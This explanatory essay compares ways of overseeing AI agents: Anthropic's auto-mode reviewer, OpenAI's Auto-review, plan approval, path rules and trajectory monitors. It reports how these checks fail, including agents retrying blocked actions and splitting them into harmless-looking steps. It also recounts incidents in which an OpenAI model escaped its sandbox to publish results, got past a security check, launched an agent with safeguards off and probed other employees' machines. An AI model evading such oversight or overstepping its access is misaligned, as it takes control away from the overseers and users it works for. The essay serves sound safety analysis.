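This is close to AWS's sorting by reversibility, except that AWS would send the top tier to a person. Replacing that person with a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, also weakens the argument from responsibility. When the classifier lets an email through, the log entry doesn't show that any person decided to send it. The user who chose auto mode, the administrator who set its rules and the company that built it all had some part. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, an automated reviewer would not be enough by itself, because Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons".

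The reviewer is a model that works in two stages. It first reads the record and gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block when in doubt. This stage is quick and takes little compute, and most actions pass. If the first verdict is to block, the reviewer is given the same material again and told to reason carefully before deciding.

Under the written rules, the reviewer must judge an action by its real effect. If the agent writes a program and then runs it, the reviewer has to consider what the program does, and it must treat a chain of commands as one action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer should block this because the job might have belonged to someone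 else.

### What the automated reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's other text and all tool outputs.

The reviewer doesn't see the agent's own words because they might be persuasive. An agent that wants to delete a branch may write that the user implicitly agreed earlier, and a reviewer that reads this could accept it. Anthropic wants the reviewer to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". The reviewer doesn't see tool results either, because planted instructions usually arrive that way. If a web page tells the agent to send its passwords to some address, the reviewer never reads the page, but it can still see that the agent is about to send passwords to a stranger. A separate detector scans tool results and adds a warning when something looks like planted instructions.

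Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer other combinations of information. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

AWS gives nearly the opposite advice: reviewers should receive the agent's reasoning. The two positions are partly compatible, since AWS has a human reviewer in mind and Anthropic has a model that must decide within moments. But a well-written justification can mislead a person too. The agent's reasoning helps a reviewer understand an unfamiliar request, but it is poor evidence that the user permitted it. An approval screen could reasonably show the reasoning below the facts, labeled as the agent's account.

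The drawback of withholding results is that the reviewer cannot always tell where something came from. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the reviewer does not know whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. In the office task, the reviewer would not see the 200 customer records, but it would see the phone numbers in the request that wrote report.pdf, because the agent includes the file's contents in that request. If the agent had written a short program to copy rows from the database into the file, the reviewer would see the program but none of the numbers.

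So this reviewer already partly judges sequences, although it decides on one action at a time. When the agent asks to email report.pdf, the reviewer can look back at the earlier request that created the file. It needs the same history to evaluate a program that the agent wrote ten steps before running it. But it has no occasion to object to the sequence itself, because steps in the first two tiers never trigger a review, and a review decides only whether the pending action may run.

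### When the agent delegates

Delegation can mislead a reviewer that relies on the user's messages. When one agent hands work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear. If the first agent decided on its own to clear out old files and delegated the job, a reviewer looking only at the second agent would conclude that the user had ordered it.

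Auto mode therefore reviews the task before the second agent starts, while the record still shows that it came from an agent. The second agent's actions then go through the same checks as the first agent's. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer examines its full list of actions before the first agent receives the result, since planted text could have redirected it partway through. If the reviewer finds a problem, the software passes the result on with a security warning in front of it. The damage may already be done by then, so this final review mainly protects the first agent's next actions.

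Anthropic's current documentation describes the same three checks and adds a review of messages that agents send to one another.

### How often it was wrong in March

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of overeager behavior, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
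| 10,000 real actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 810 of the 850 false alarms in the first set, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in twelve would be very annoying to use.

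The 17% miss rate is the most informative figure and also the least certain. It is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterward. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to notice.

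In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewer took the related instruction as permission, although it didn't mention force-pushing. In other cases, the reviewer took the user's earlier approval of something similar as permission. Anthropic reported that it tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

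A person could easily make the same mistake with the email to Dana. A more careful reviewer would check whether the user agreed to the part of the action that makes it dangerous.

Anthropic judged a 17% miss rate to be a large improvement over switching off all prompts, but arguably worse than reading every prompt carefully.

### What happens after a refusal

A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but long runs contain many actions. If each action independently has a 0.4% chance of a wrongful block, the chance of at least one in a run of 500 actions is

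1 − (1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.865.

About 86% of such runs would therefore have at least one false block, with an average of two per run. In practice the errors probably cluster, because a project that needs one unusual command will need it repeatedly, so fewer runs would be affected but each of those would have more false blocks. Either way, if a refusal ended the run, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily.

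In auto mode, the run continues after a refusal, and the agent is told to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block, so a false alarm does little harm. But an agent set on a forbidden outcome can also try again, which gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer missed each attempt with an independent probability of 17%, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that blocks a command once will probably block it again, but an agent that varies its approach could do better than one that repeats itself.

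For this reason, Anthropic's auto mode stops and returns the decision to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Three false alarms in a row would almost never happen by chance, so three straight refusals usually have a systematic cause. The cause may be an agent that keeps attempting refused actions or, as Anthropic's documentation suggests, a reviewer that lacks information about the user's systems. But at a rate of 0.4% per action, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions, so an agent running for several days could reach it without doing anything wrong.

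The rule has changed for unattended runs. In March, the software ended such a run when it reached the limit. According to Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. That suits someone who wants a result in the morning, but it removes the limit from runs where nobody is there to notice repeated attempts.

### Auto mode since March

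Starting August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Its evidence included a comparison in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did. In current versions, auto mode is the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, with some exceptions, such as organizations under a health-privacy configuration. The usual reviewing model has also changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Sonnet 5, so the March error rates apply to the older model.

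Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with adversarial cases and shared some of them with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Anthropic reports that misses fell from 12% to 7% across the shared cases and a second set it never saw. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. This is good evidence of real improvement, since Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to those cases. The 7% is not comparable with the 17% from March, which measured misses on agents' own overreach rather than on deliberately constructed attacks.

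Several changes address the confusion about consent. A user's message now has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't say which branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user says that the permission is lasting. The reviewer is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or do it by hand. Another rule blocks outgoing messages that include sensitive details the user did not authorize for that recipient. Under that rule, "email it to Dana at the consultants" should not allow an agent to send Dana the phone numbers.

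Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the reviewer treats this as a reason to block any push until the user withdraws the limit, and the agent cannot lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But the limit exists only in the conversation, which the reviewer rereads at each check, so it can disappear if the software replaces old messages with a summary. This is more likely in a long run. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which code enforces.

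Even with these changes, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI introduced a similar reviewer for Codex, its programming agent, in April 2026. Codex works inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit certain files and run commands but normally cannot reach the network. It needs permission only for actions that go beyond these limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second Codex agent decides on these requests in place of the user.

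A snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI illustrates the effect. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval, but Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overeager actions. For planted instructions, it refused 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues note, however, that the researchers often agreed that the missed cases were not serious. Comparing these miss rates of about 10% with auto mode's 17% means little, because the 17% came from real incidents.

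Auto-review's model receives more of the record than auto mode's does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the model receives the messages the agent showed to the user and the relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also make read-only checks. This access lets it trace where a job name or a file came from, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

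A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs offers limited evidence on this choice. Of 720 attempts to hijack an agent with planted instructions, none succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, nearly all the attacks still failed against the Claude models, while 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the two products therefore came largely from the underlying models, though Auto-review prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

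The April figures are probably out of date too. At the time, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) announced that this model would be removed from Codex on August 31 for users who sign in with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's Auto-review handles repeated refusals differently, interrupting the agent after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews of the same turn. Because old refusals drop out of the count, occasional false alarms should not stop a long, harmless run, as they could in auto mode. But an agent refused once in every six reviews could continue indefinitely, whereas auto mode's running total would eventually reach its limit. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry, and can refuse it if the policy does not let users permit that kind of action.

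Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect a system of this kind to offer firm guarantees. They also say it does not protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmless-looking request to leave the sandbox, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

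## The case for agreeing the plan and its limits in advance

A request for approval usually comes late. By the time the office agent asks to email report.pdf, it has done most of the work. Some researchers would have the manager make the main decision at the start, by agreeing to a plan and its limits, such as "totals only" and "send it to nobody but Dana". Software would then hold the agent to both for the rest of the run.

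A plan only predicts what the agent will do, and the agent may misread or abandon it. A limit rules out certain results however the agent goes about the work, and a developer can often write it as code that runs outside the model. Studies of plan approval have had mixed results, so the case for agreeing both in advance depends heavily on the limits.

### What a plan shows

With *plan approval*, a person approves the agent's plan before work begins. Someone who reads the office agent's planned steps together, from the database search to the email, can see that customer data would leave the company. They can also notice a missing step, such as checking the figures. Prompts about single actions can't reveal an omission, because they appear only when the agent is about to act.

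Mistakes are also easier to fix at this stage. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. The agent plans to look on Amazon, but the user knows that only Microsoft's site officially sells the charger, so they can fix this by changing one line of the plan. Without the plan, the user might not discover the mistake until the wrong charger arrived.

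However, a plan can't include what the agent has yet to discover, such as the phone numbers in the search results. It can also rest on unstated assumptions. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten people who use programming agents at work. One described a plan that could not work because of a network restriction, which another team had documented deep in its wiki. The agent had not found the restriction, and nothing in the plan indicated that it might exist.

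### Trust in plausible plans

A plan protects the user only if the user can tell a good one from a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it ran, and the others had to use it as written. In each group, some could check and correct every action, while the others had to accept whatever the agent did. Three of the six plans were flawed, and participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the correct outcome.

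Participants who could not edit the plans trusted both the sound plans and the flawed ones about 87% of the time, averaged over the three tasks. He and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the flawed plans because those plans looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the task required.

Some of that trust was justified, since the flawed plan for the credit card task still led to the correct result in 78% of fully automatic runs. The flawed plan for a currency task never led to the correct result in such runs because it put two transactions into one step. The study's software turned each step into a single action, so one transaction never happened. This failure is partly an artifact of the software, although a tutorial had told participants how to write steps.

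Letting people edit the plans did not reliably help. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but on average it worsened all three plans that were already sound. In an alarm-setting task, the success rate under automatic execution fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit a plan that had nothing wrong with it.

An agent can produce the wrong result even when a person has correctly approved its plan. In a task about planning a trip to Japan, the plan was sound, and 81% of those who saw it unedited trusted it. Yet only 6% of the fully automatic runs succeeded, because the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. The success rate was 23% when people could correct individual actions.

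The agent in this study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its failure rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail now. The finding about trust is more likely to hold. Better models write fewer flawed plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot, particularly for users who are used to plans that work.

### A better way to review plans

Six of the ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or moved straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result.

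Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that presents a plan as a structured document. It lists the agent's assumptions with the evidence for each, its main decisions with the alternatives it rejected, and tests for deciding when each phase is complete. The reviewer can comment on or reject any part. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and the other with the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans with nobody watching.

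| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Reviewers' requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Reviewers' corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Reviewers' additions that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

The fourth row counts requests that developers made during review and that were included in the accepted plan, limited to those Felder and colleagues could check afterward. With the built-in mode, the agents ignored or only partly carried out seven of these 18 requests. One developer asked the agent to finish by comparing its work with every requirement. The agent added this step to the plan and the developer accepted the plan, but the agent ended its run without making the comparison.

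Waypoint did much better, but the study doesn't show which part of it was responsible. Waypoint changed the review screen and also instructed the agent to check each criterion while working and record the evidence. That instruction may explain more of the improvement than the extra ten minutes of reading. The plans also made no difference to whether the main features worked. All 32 implementations passed the tests of the required behavior, and so did 16 that agents produced without a plan.

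Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan unsupervised, rating their willingness at 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38. But they scored no better on a short quiz about the code and the plan, so their confidence did not come from measurably better understanding. It may still have been justified, given how closely the agents followed Waypoint plans.

### When a changed plan needs fresh consent

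Liu and colleagues analysed 16,991 runs by programming agents and found that the agents often departed from the plans they had been given (cited in Felder and colleagues). Some departures are mistakes, but others are sensible responses to what the agent has learned. If the customer database turns out to store reasons for leaving in a separate table, the agent should look there, even though the plan didn't mention it.

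In Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, a model reviews progress after each round of work and records whether the task needs a new plan. If it does, the run returns to planning and the user must approve the revision. The weakness is that the model decides what counts as a new plan, so the user won't be asked about a departure that the model treats as a detail of the current step.

Asking about every departure from the plan would bring back the constant prompts that plan approval was supposed to avoid. Felder and colleagues propose renewing approval when the scope, assumptions or supporting evidence change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping an agent's boundaries in place when its plan changes. Together, these recommendations suggest that the agent should ask again if a change affects something the person relied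 on when agreeing to the plan.

In the office task, the agent would not need fresh consent to search the database in smaller batches. If the live database were down, it probably would need consent to use last month's backup, since the manager assumed the figures were current. If Dana's mail server rejected the attachment, the agent would certainly need consent to post the report at a public web link, because the manager agreed to one recipient.

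Ordinary software can detect the public link by comparing the new destination with the approved one, but it can't easily detect that someone was relying on current figures unless the plan includes that assumption. This is a good reason to write assumptions into plans, as Waypoint does, and to put the most important limits into code.

### Rules that depend on the path

A *path rule* is a rule, enforced by code, whose verdict on the next action depends on the actions before it. Kaptein and colleagues define a general form for such rules. Before each action, a function

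p(A, P, s, Σ)

returns a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the action would violate a particular policy. Here A is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, and s is the proposed action with its details. Σ is the state of the organization, meaning facts that one agent's path may not contain, such as which other agents have opened data on a pending deal. The function must always return the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

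Ordinary access control fits this form as a special case. It gives each agent a list of permitted kinds of action, and

p = 0 if the kind of action is on the agent's list, and p = 1 otherwise.

Permissions don't depend on the agent's earlier steps, the details of the action or the state of the organization. An agent with permission to read the database and send email can therefore always do both, in any order and with any contents. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email customer data", makes a violation less likely, but it doesn't evaluate the action or stop it.

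Take the rule "no external email after reading restricted records", and suppose that the company has labeled its customer records as restricted. The software keeps one extra piece of information, r, which starts at 0 and becomes 1 once any action has returned restricted records. The rule gives p = 1 if the proposed action is an email to an outside address and r = 1. Otherwise it gives p = 0. In the run below, the agent also sends the manager a draft:

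| Proposed action | r before the action | Access control | Path rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the customer database | 0 | Allow | p = 0, allow |
| 2. Write report.pdf | 1 | Allow | p = 0, allow |
| 3. Email the draft to the manager | 1 | Allow | p = 0, allow |
| 4. Email report.pdf to Dana | 1 | Allow | p = 1, block |

If the agent had emailed Dana before the search to say that a report was coming, r would still have been 0 and the email would have gone out. The path rule can treat two emails to the same person differently because of what happened between them. To stop the fourth action with access control alone, the company would have to remove the agent's access to either the database or email, and then the agent could not do the task.

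This rule takes little compute, since the software updates r after each action instead of rereading the whole path. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful rules to work this way, with a few stored values such as the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read.

The rule is also too strict for the office task. It depends on what the agent has read, not on what it has written, so it would block a report that contained only totals. One remedy is to pause the run and ask a person. Kaptein and colleagues include a rule that blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path contains a human approval. But as stated, any earlier approval would satisfy this rule, so approving a harmless note to Dana would also allow the agent to send the report. A developer would need to tie the approval to the exact email, as the UT Austin slides recommend.

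Rules can also give intermediate scores. One of their examples divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read so far by the top of the scale. If customer records rate 3 out of 4, any later attempt to send data outside scores 0.75, and the organization decides which scores should let an action through, pause the run or end it. When several rules apply, the framework combines them as

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

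This is the probability of at least one violation if violations of different rules are independent. Ten rules that each return 0.05 give v ≈ 0.40, which might be enough to stop an action that no single rule would have stopped. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge this problem. It would be worse if several rules responded to the same fact, because the formula would count that fact several times.

Their paper offers a framework and reports no experiments. All three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing software of this kind. Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has calibrated them against real rates of violation. This matters little for yes-or-no rules like the one about restricted records, but it means that an intermediate score such as 0.75 can't yet be usefully treated as a probability.

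### Checking order while the model writes

Other researchers have tested path rules. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C, which checks a tool call before the call leaves the model. It works roughly like this:

1. A developer writes the rules in a small formal language. One rule for a shop's customer service agent says that before the agent opens an order, it must have identified the user, and the order must belong to that user.
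2. When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C provisionally adds the call to the record of the run.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks the extended record against the rules.
4. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes it and has the model write another, with the rejected version made less likely. Commercial models run on their makers' servers and don't expose the necessary probabilities, so for these Agent-C discards the whole response and prompts the model again.
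5. If the model can't produce a permitted call within a set number of attempts, it receives an error message explaining the possible reasons.

Agent-C can also look up facts that the path doesn't contain. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original payment method. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, although its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C checking the requested account against the order's payment record, the agent refused and referred the case to a person.

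Kamath and colleagues ran the system on simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline:

| Model | Followed the rules, without and with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4%, then 100% | 71.8%, then 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7%, then 100% | 66.1%, then 70.6% |

Agent-C never releases a call that breaks its rules, so the 100% figures show only that the enforcement works, not that the rules capture everything the shop wants. The completion figures are more informative. Strict enforcement could easily have left agents stuck, but they completed slightly more tasks. Part of that gain may come from how completion was defined, since a task counted as complete only if the agent had also followed the rules.

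Blocking an agent's calls works for rules about what must happen first, such as identifying the user before opening an order, but less well for duties that come later. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, blocking a call can't make the agent comply. When a run ends before the agent has fulfilled such a duty, Agent-C can only report an error.

### Refusing a combination of permitted tools

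Applying path rules requires knowing what each tool does, and a tool's description may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) addresses this by examining tools before an agent uses them. The system reads each tool's description, records its requests to the operating system, observes its effects in a mock run and analyzes its source code. It turns the findings into simple facts, for example that a tool reads local files or contacts the network.

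Rules then combine these facts with the current task and the earlier steps. ToolGuardian may permit a tool that reads private files, or one that contacts the network to check the weather, when an agent uses only one of them. If the agent uses the first and then the second, the private data could leave the machine, so ToolGuardian can block the network request.

Ravindran and Deochake tried three ways of applying the policy: formal logic, hand-written scores and checks, and a language model that read the policy. All three gave the right verdict in all 20 test scenarios, which included single actions and combinations of actions. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the rules about combinations and about whether a tool's effects matched what it was supposed to do. This is decent evidence that such rules matter, but it doesn't show that formal logic is more accurate than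 the other two methods. Twenty scenarios are also too few to establish a low error rate. Even if they were a random sample of real cases, a perfect score would be compatible with a true error rate of about 14%.

Screening tools in advance was harder. The logic-based version was tested on 16 tools, half of them malicious, and judged 14 correctly (88%). Adding evidence from source code exposed more dangerous behavior, but also made the system block more harmless tools that had powerful abilities.

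### The objection that nobody can list every bad sequence

An agent with 20 tools can choose among about ten trillion sequences of ten actions, without counting different recipients, files and amounts. No one can review them all and mark the forbidden ones. A skeptic could conclude that rules about sequences will catch the few disasters somebody imagined and miss the rest.

Defenders can reply that a good rule describes a boundary, so a single rule can cover an unlimited number of action sequences. "No external email after reading restricted records" covers every run that reads such records and later tries to email someone outside, whatever happens in between. Enforcing a $500 spending limit requires only a running total. The company can also list the destinations it permits instead of those it forbids. Magentic-UI has a setting for approved websites, and its browsing agent needs the user's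 explicit approval to visit any others. Kaptein and colleagues suggest templates for common limits, which a compliance officer could fill in without programming.

This reply mostly answers the objection about numbers, because a few limits on data, money and destinations can rule out a large share of the most serious outcomes. But somebody has to choose those limits, and people may avoid committing to any.

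In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people outside the software industry a simulated day with an agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The last group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

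The people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Yan could not determine why. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that the risky cases were already under control.

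These results are evidence against relying on a form with an "ask" option to protect ordinary users, but much weaker evidence against enforced limits. The "allow" and "never" rules together covered 46 unwanted actions and blocked 31 of them. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked every unwanted action in that category without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. The categories were very broad, and "never" rules in the study blocked 11 actions that the user's task required. Narrower limits, such as a sum of money or a list of recipients, might be easier to commit to. The day was simulated, so participants had no money or privacy of their own at stake.

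### What broad limits leave uncovered

An agent can do the wrong thing while staying inside every limit. It could spend $400 of a $500 budget on the wrong stock, or send Dana a report that blames the wrong cause for the lost customers. A "totals only" limit can also fail to protect privacy. If only one customer in a small town left, the total for that town describes one person. Someone would have to notice this in the work, or have thought of it when writing the limit.

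Limits also apply only to actions the software can observe. An agent that can run programs might write its own function for sending email instead of using the email tool that the rule covers. A long program may also appear in the path as a single action, even if it contains both a database search and an upload. Kaptein and colleagues recommend restricting the ability to run code in high-risk settings, or confining it to an environment that the rules govern.

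They also assume that agents don't study the rules and plan around them. They considered this reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, because an agent with long-term memory could learn to take steps that each score low but together reach a prohibited result. The long-running model that got around OpenAI's controls on single actions makes the assumption look even weaker.

Finally, a rule that follows one run's path starts over with the next run. On Monday, an agent might copy customer records into an unlabeled file in a shared folder. On Tuesday, another agent could email that file to Dana, and its own path would include no restricted records. The organization's shared state could connect the two runs only if the software had recorded where the file's contents came from.

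## The case for supervising the whole run

A limit works only if somebody foresaw the danger and wrote a rule against it. Under the third view, supervising the whole run, a person or a monitor can step in over a problem that no rule covers, such as the phone numbers in the office agent's draft.

An overseer who follows the run can also use evidence that is often left out when judging a single action. One failed attempt to open a restricted folder may be a mistake, but five attempts by five different routes suggest that the agent is trying to get around the restriction. The overseer can then object to the approach as well as to the latest step. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission systems distinguish these two objections. For example, a manager who refuses an upload may mean "not that file" or "stop sending customer data anywhere".

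### A model that kept trying

The most detailed case for this view comes from OpenAI's account of July 20, 2026. About two months earlier, the company had announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use under monitoring, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed.

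Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they hit the limits of their sandbox. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. After finding a significant improvement, it had two conflicting sets of instructions. Its own were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's were to submit them to a public GitHub repository. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around the sandbox and then publishing its result. Earlier models had not found a way out and had given up on the submission.

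The model had two conflicting instructions, which makes the posting a little easier to understand. But the sandbox was meant to block outside access, which was a second strong sign that the model's users did not want the result published.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security check blocked its first attempt, but the model then got past the check through steps that each looked acceptable. It said in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the check, so anyone who read the record could easily have seen the problem.

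OpenAI concluded that a model working for a long time can learn what an approval system fails to catch. The company paused internal access, rebuilt the safeguards, tested them and then restored limited access.

### The four safeguards

OpenAI began by turning the failures it had observed into adversarial evaluations. It wanted them to resemble real use in content and length, since a short test gives a model little chance to try a fifth or sixth route around an obstacle. OpenAI reports that better results on the new evaluations led to safer behavior in real use. Such tests are still limited to variations on failures someone has already noticed, and the company acknowledges that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate everything.

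OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions, because it had found that its models became worse at this over long runs. If a model forgets "post only to Slack" after six hours, a monitor has to catch a mistake that better memory would have prevented. According to OpenAI, the trained model followed its instructions through longer runs.

The third safeguard is a trajectory monitor that looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limit or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. The pause is needed because if the monitor only sent an alert at midnight, the run could continue until the user woke up. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often.

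This monitor checks for evasion of limits, which is narrower than judging where a run is heading. It would probably not flag an agent that stayed within every limit but did the task badly. Someone who knows what the work is for would have to catch that.

Finally, OpenAI made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions. A person who receives an alert may have to understand many hours of work before deciding whether to let the agent continue. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface for watching and steering several long-running agents, and found that it helped people locate key elements in the records 38% faster. This leaves people more time to decide what to do, though it doesn't guarantee a better decision.

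### The replay test

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards added. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

In the account, OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks it replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards caught, or how often they stopped harmless work. It also warns that the model might not attempt the same bad action in a replay, because the model's choices are partly random and the company could not recreate the original conditions exactly. OpenAI had also used observed failures to build its new evaluations, so tasks that had already produced failures were a fairly easy test of the improved system.

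OpenAI gives three examples of the misses:

- The model started a second agent with approval prompts and the sandbox switched off, although it did not need to do this for its task.
- After noticing that a machine it used had disappeared, it explored other machines belonging to its user and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into machines belonging to other employees.
- When its commands kept hanging, it issued one that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it took effect.

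The last example makes the severity rating less reassuring. The command did no damage because it timed out, not because anything detected the danger. If the same command had run on a machine with unsaved work, the miss might have received a different rating.

By July 20, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That is encouraging, but the period was short and access was limited. Evidence on how accurate trajectory monitors are in general comes from other studies.

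After its next publicized incident, OpenAI combined closer supervision with stricter limits on what its models could reach. On August 18 it announced tighter sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, because an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The analysis firm Constellation Research connects these changes to OpenAI's models breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

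### More work than one person can watch

Approving every step becomes less practical as agents do more between messages from the user. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

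Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, most of them using Claude Code. By September 2026, the 99.9th percentile in their data was almost an hour. The two groups of users differ, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of growth.

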